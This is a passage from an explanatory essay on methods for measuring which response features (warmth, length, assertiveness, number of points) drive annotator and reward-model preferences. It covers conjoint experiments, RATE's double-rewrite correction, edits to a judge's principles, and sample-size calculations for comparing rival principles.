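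However, the experiment did not completely isolate assertiveness. It measured the combined effect of everything the hidden instructions changed. The instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis of errors, and report that including them doesn't change the conclusions much. But if models refuse the harder requests, the remaining cautious responses will answer easier ones, so the groups are no longer strictly comparable. Assertiveness was also hard to separate from complexity, because people rated simply worded responses as less assertive.

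### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) set out the statistical basis for this design in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. In one of their examples, Americans chose from pairs of hypothetical immigrants whose education, occupation, language skills and other attributes varied at random.

A researcher could write eight versions of a chatbot's answer, one for each combination of short or long, warm or neutral, and plain or bulleted. Annotators then compare randomly drawn versions. The effect of warmth is the share of comparisons that warm versions win minus the share that neutral versions win, which Hainmueller and colleagues call the average marginal component effect. Randomisation ensures that warm versions are no more likely than neutral ones to be long or bulleted, so the researcher can measure all three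 effects from the same choices.

The average depends on which other features appear and how often. If half the responses contained a serious error, warmth would decide fewer comparisons and its measured effect would shrink, even though the annotators valued it just as much.

An average can also differ from what most people want. Suppose responses vary only in warmth and length. Forty percent of annotators choose by tone first and prefer warmth. The other 60% choose the shorter response or, if the lengths are equal, the neutral one.

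| Annotators | Warm versions win | Neutral versions win | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% who put tone first | 75% | 25% | +50 points |
| 60% who put length first | 37.5% | 62.5% | −25 points |
| Everyone | 52.5% | 47.5% | +5 points |

The average effect of warmth is positive even though 60% of annotators prefer a neutral tone. The minority who prefer warmth put it ahead of other features, so their preference decides more comparisons. "Select the warmer response" would therefore summarize the average fairly but misdescribe most annotators. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik, 2022) makes this criticism of election studies.

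Analysing each annotator separately would reveal the two groups, but it requires many choices from each person. Even with 100 comparisons between otherwise identical warm and neutral versions, the margin of error for one person is about ten percentage points.

### Rewrites that change too much

Language models can easily produce altered responses, but they rarely change only one thing. A model prompted to make an answer warmer may also correct its spelling, and annotators may then prefer the new answer for its spelling.

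Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction. They study reward models rather than people, and ask how much a feature such as length or positive sentiment changes the score. Instead of comparing the original response with a rewrite, they rewrite it twice. The first rewrite removes the feature and the second puts it back, and they compare the two rewrites:

$$\text{effect} = R(\text{feature removed, then restored}) - R(\text{feature removed})$$

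Here *R* is the reward model's score. The language model has rewritten both texts, so side effects such as corrected spelling should appear in both and cancel out. If the original response lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives a corrected effect of zero. Across the whole experiment, the corrected estimate stayed close to zero however many typos they added, while the estimate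 from a single rewrite grew steadily worse.

The correction also matters for real reward models. Simply comparing the scores of longer and shorter responses gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

Researchers could use the same idea with human annotators by showing them the two rewrites. But the proof that the method works relies on two assumptions that may not hold in this setting. The first is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for typos but doubtful for length, because a model may drop points when it shortens an answer and add new ones when it lengthens it. Length and content would then still change together after two rewrites. The second is that side effects add the same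 amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. But an annotator might enjoy a joke in a polished answer and find the same joke irritating in a clumsy one.

The effect of changing a feature can also depend on whether the original response had it. Reber and colleagues therefore distinguish between removing a feature from responses that have it and adding it to responses that don't. For example, making a hedged answer confident might win over many annotators, even if making a confident answer hedged would lose few.

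### Editing the judge's instructions

Altering the list of principles takes much less work than altering the responses. A researcher can delete or reverse a principle such as "select the longer response" and see how far the judge's agreement with the recorded choices falls. Such a test can show whether the list's content matters, as it did when Findeis and colleagues replaced tested principles with untested ones on AlpacaEval.

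Deleting a principle from the list can only show what influences the judge, because the annotators had already made their choices. Suppose an annotator dislikes length, but the responses she prefers for other reasons happen to be longer. Deleting a principle favoring longer responses could still lower the judge's agreement with her choices. If length was her reason, deleting the principle may change nothing, either because the list contains a near-duplicate or because the judge prefers long answers anyway.

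When Clifford and colleagues swapped combining rules and reader models, they too were testing the judge's side of the process and not the annotators.

### A test for two rival principles

Suppose an algorithm recovers "select the longer response" in one run and "select the response that covers more points" in another, and the lists of principles from the two runs score equally well. To compare the two principles, a researcher needs new choices from annotators on pairs where the principles disagree, such as a long answer with two points and a short one with four.

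On these pairs, whenever one principle matches the annotator's choice, the other doesn't. A success rate of 60% for one therefore means 40% for the other. If the researcher already knows that the rates are 60% and 40%, and only wants to know which principle has which, the number of pairs needed for a 5% risk of picking the wrong one is about

$$n = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 65$$

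The numerator reflects how much the result varies by chance, and the denominator is the squared distance from an even split. The researcher also has to consider that neither principle may be better. They need about 194 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 60% rate as significantly different from 50% at the usual 5% level.

Selecting the pairs saves much work. If the principles disagree on only 5% of ordinary pairs, a random sample would need about 3,900 pairs to include 194 useful ones, and the two principles' overall agreement scores would differ by just one percentage point. A researcher could search an existing dataset for disagreements or write new responses. In either case, people should check the number of points, since a reader model might count them differently.

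The calculation treats the choices as independent, but one person's habits affect all of that person's choices. If ten annotators judge 20 pairs each, and choices by the same person have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 200 choices provide about as much information as 69 independent ones. Recruiting more annotators is better if the question is about the group, while collecting more choices from each is better if it is about individuals, since an overall rate of 60% could come from two groups with opposite tastes.

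Pairs that set the two principles against each other are also not enough. An annotator who picks the short answer with four points may value points or dislike length. Two more kinds of pairs can distinguish these reasons.

| Pair | Values points | Values length | Dislikes length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short with four points, or long with two | Short | Long | Short |
| Four points or two, same length | Four points | No preference | No preference |
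| Long or short, same points | No preference | Long | Short |

Even with all three kinds, a third feature might explain the results. For example, answers with more points could look better organised, and annotators might be responding to the organisation. Further pairs could test alternative explanations, but only those that someone has thought of. People may also judge specially written pairs differently from ordinary ones, particularly if they notice that the answers keep differing in the same way.

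If annotators consistently choose the answer with more points, this is evidence that the number of points influences them. They might value the extra information, or they might take a long list as a sign that the writer is an expert. Researchers could try to distinguish these motives by testing pairs in which the extra points are plainly useless, or by asking the annotators. But choices alone can't distinguish motives that would lead to the same choice in every possible pair.
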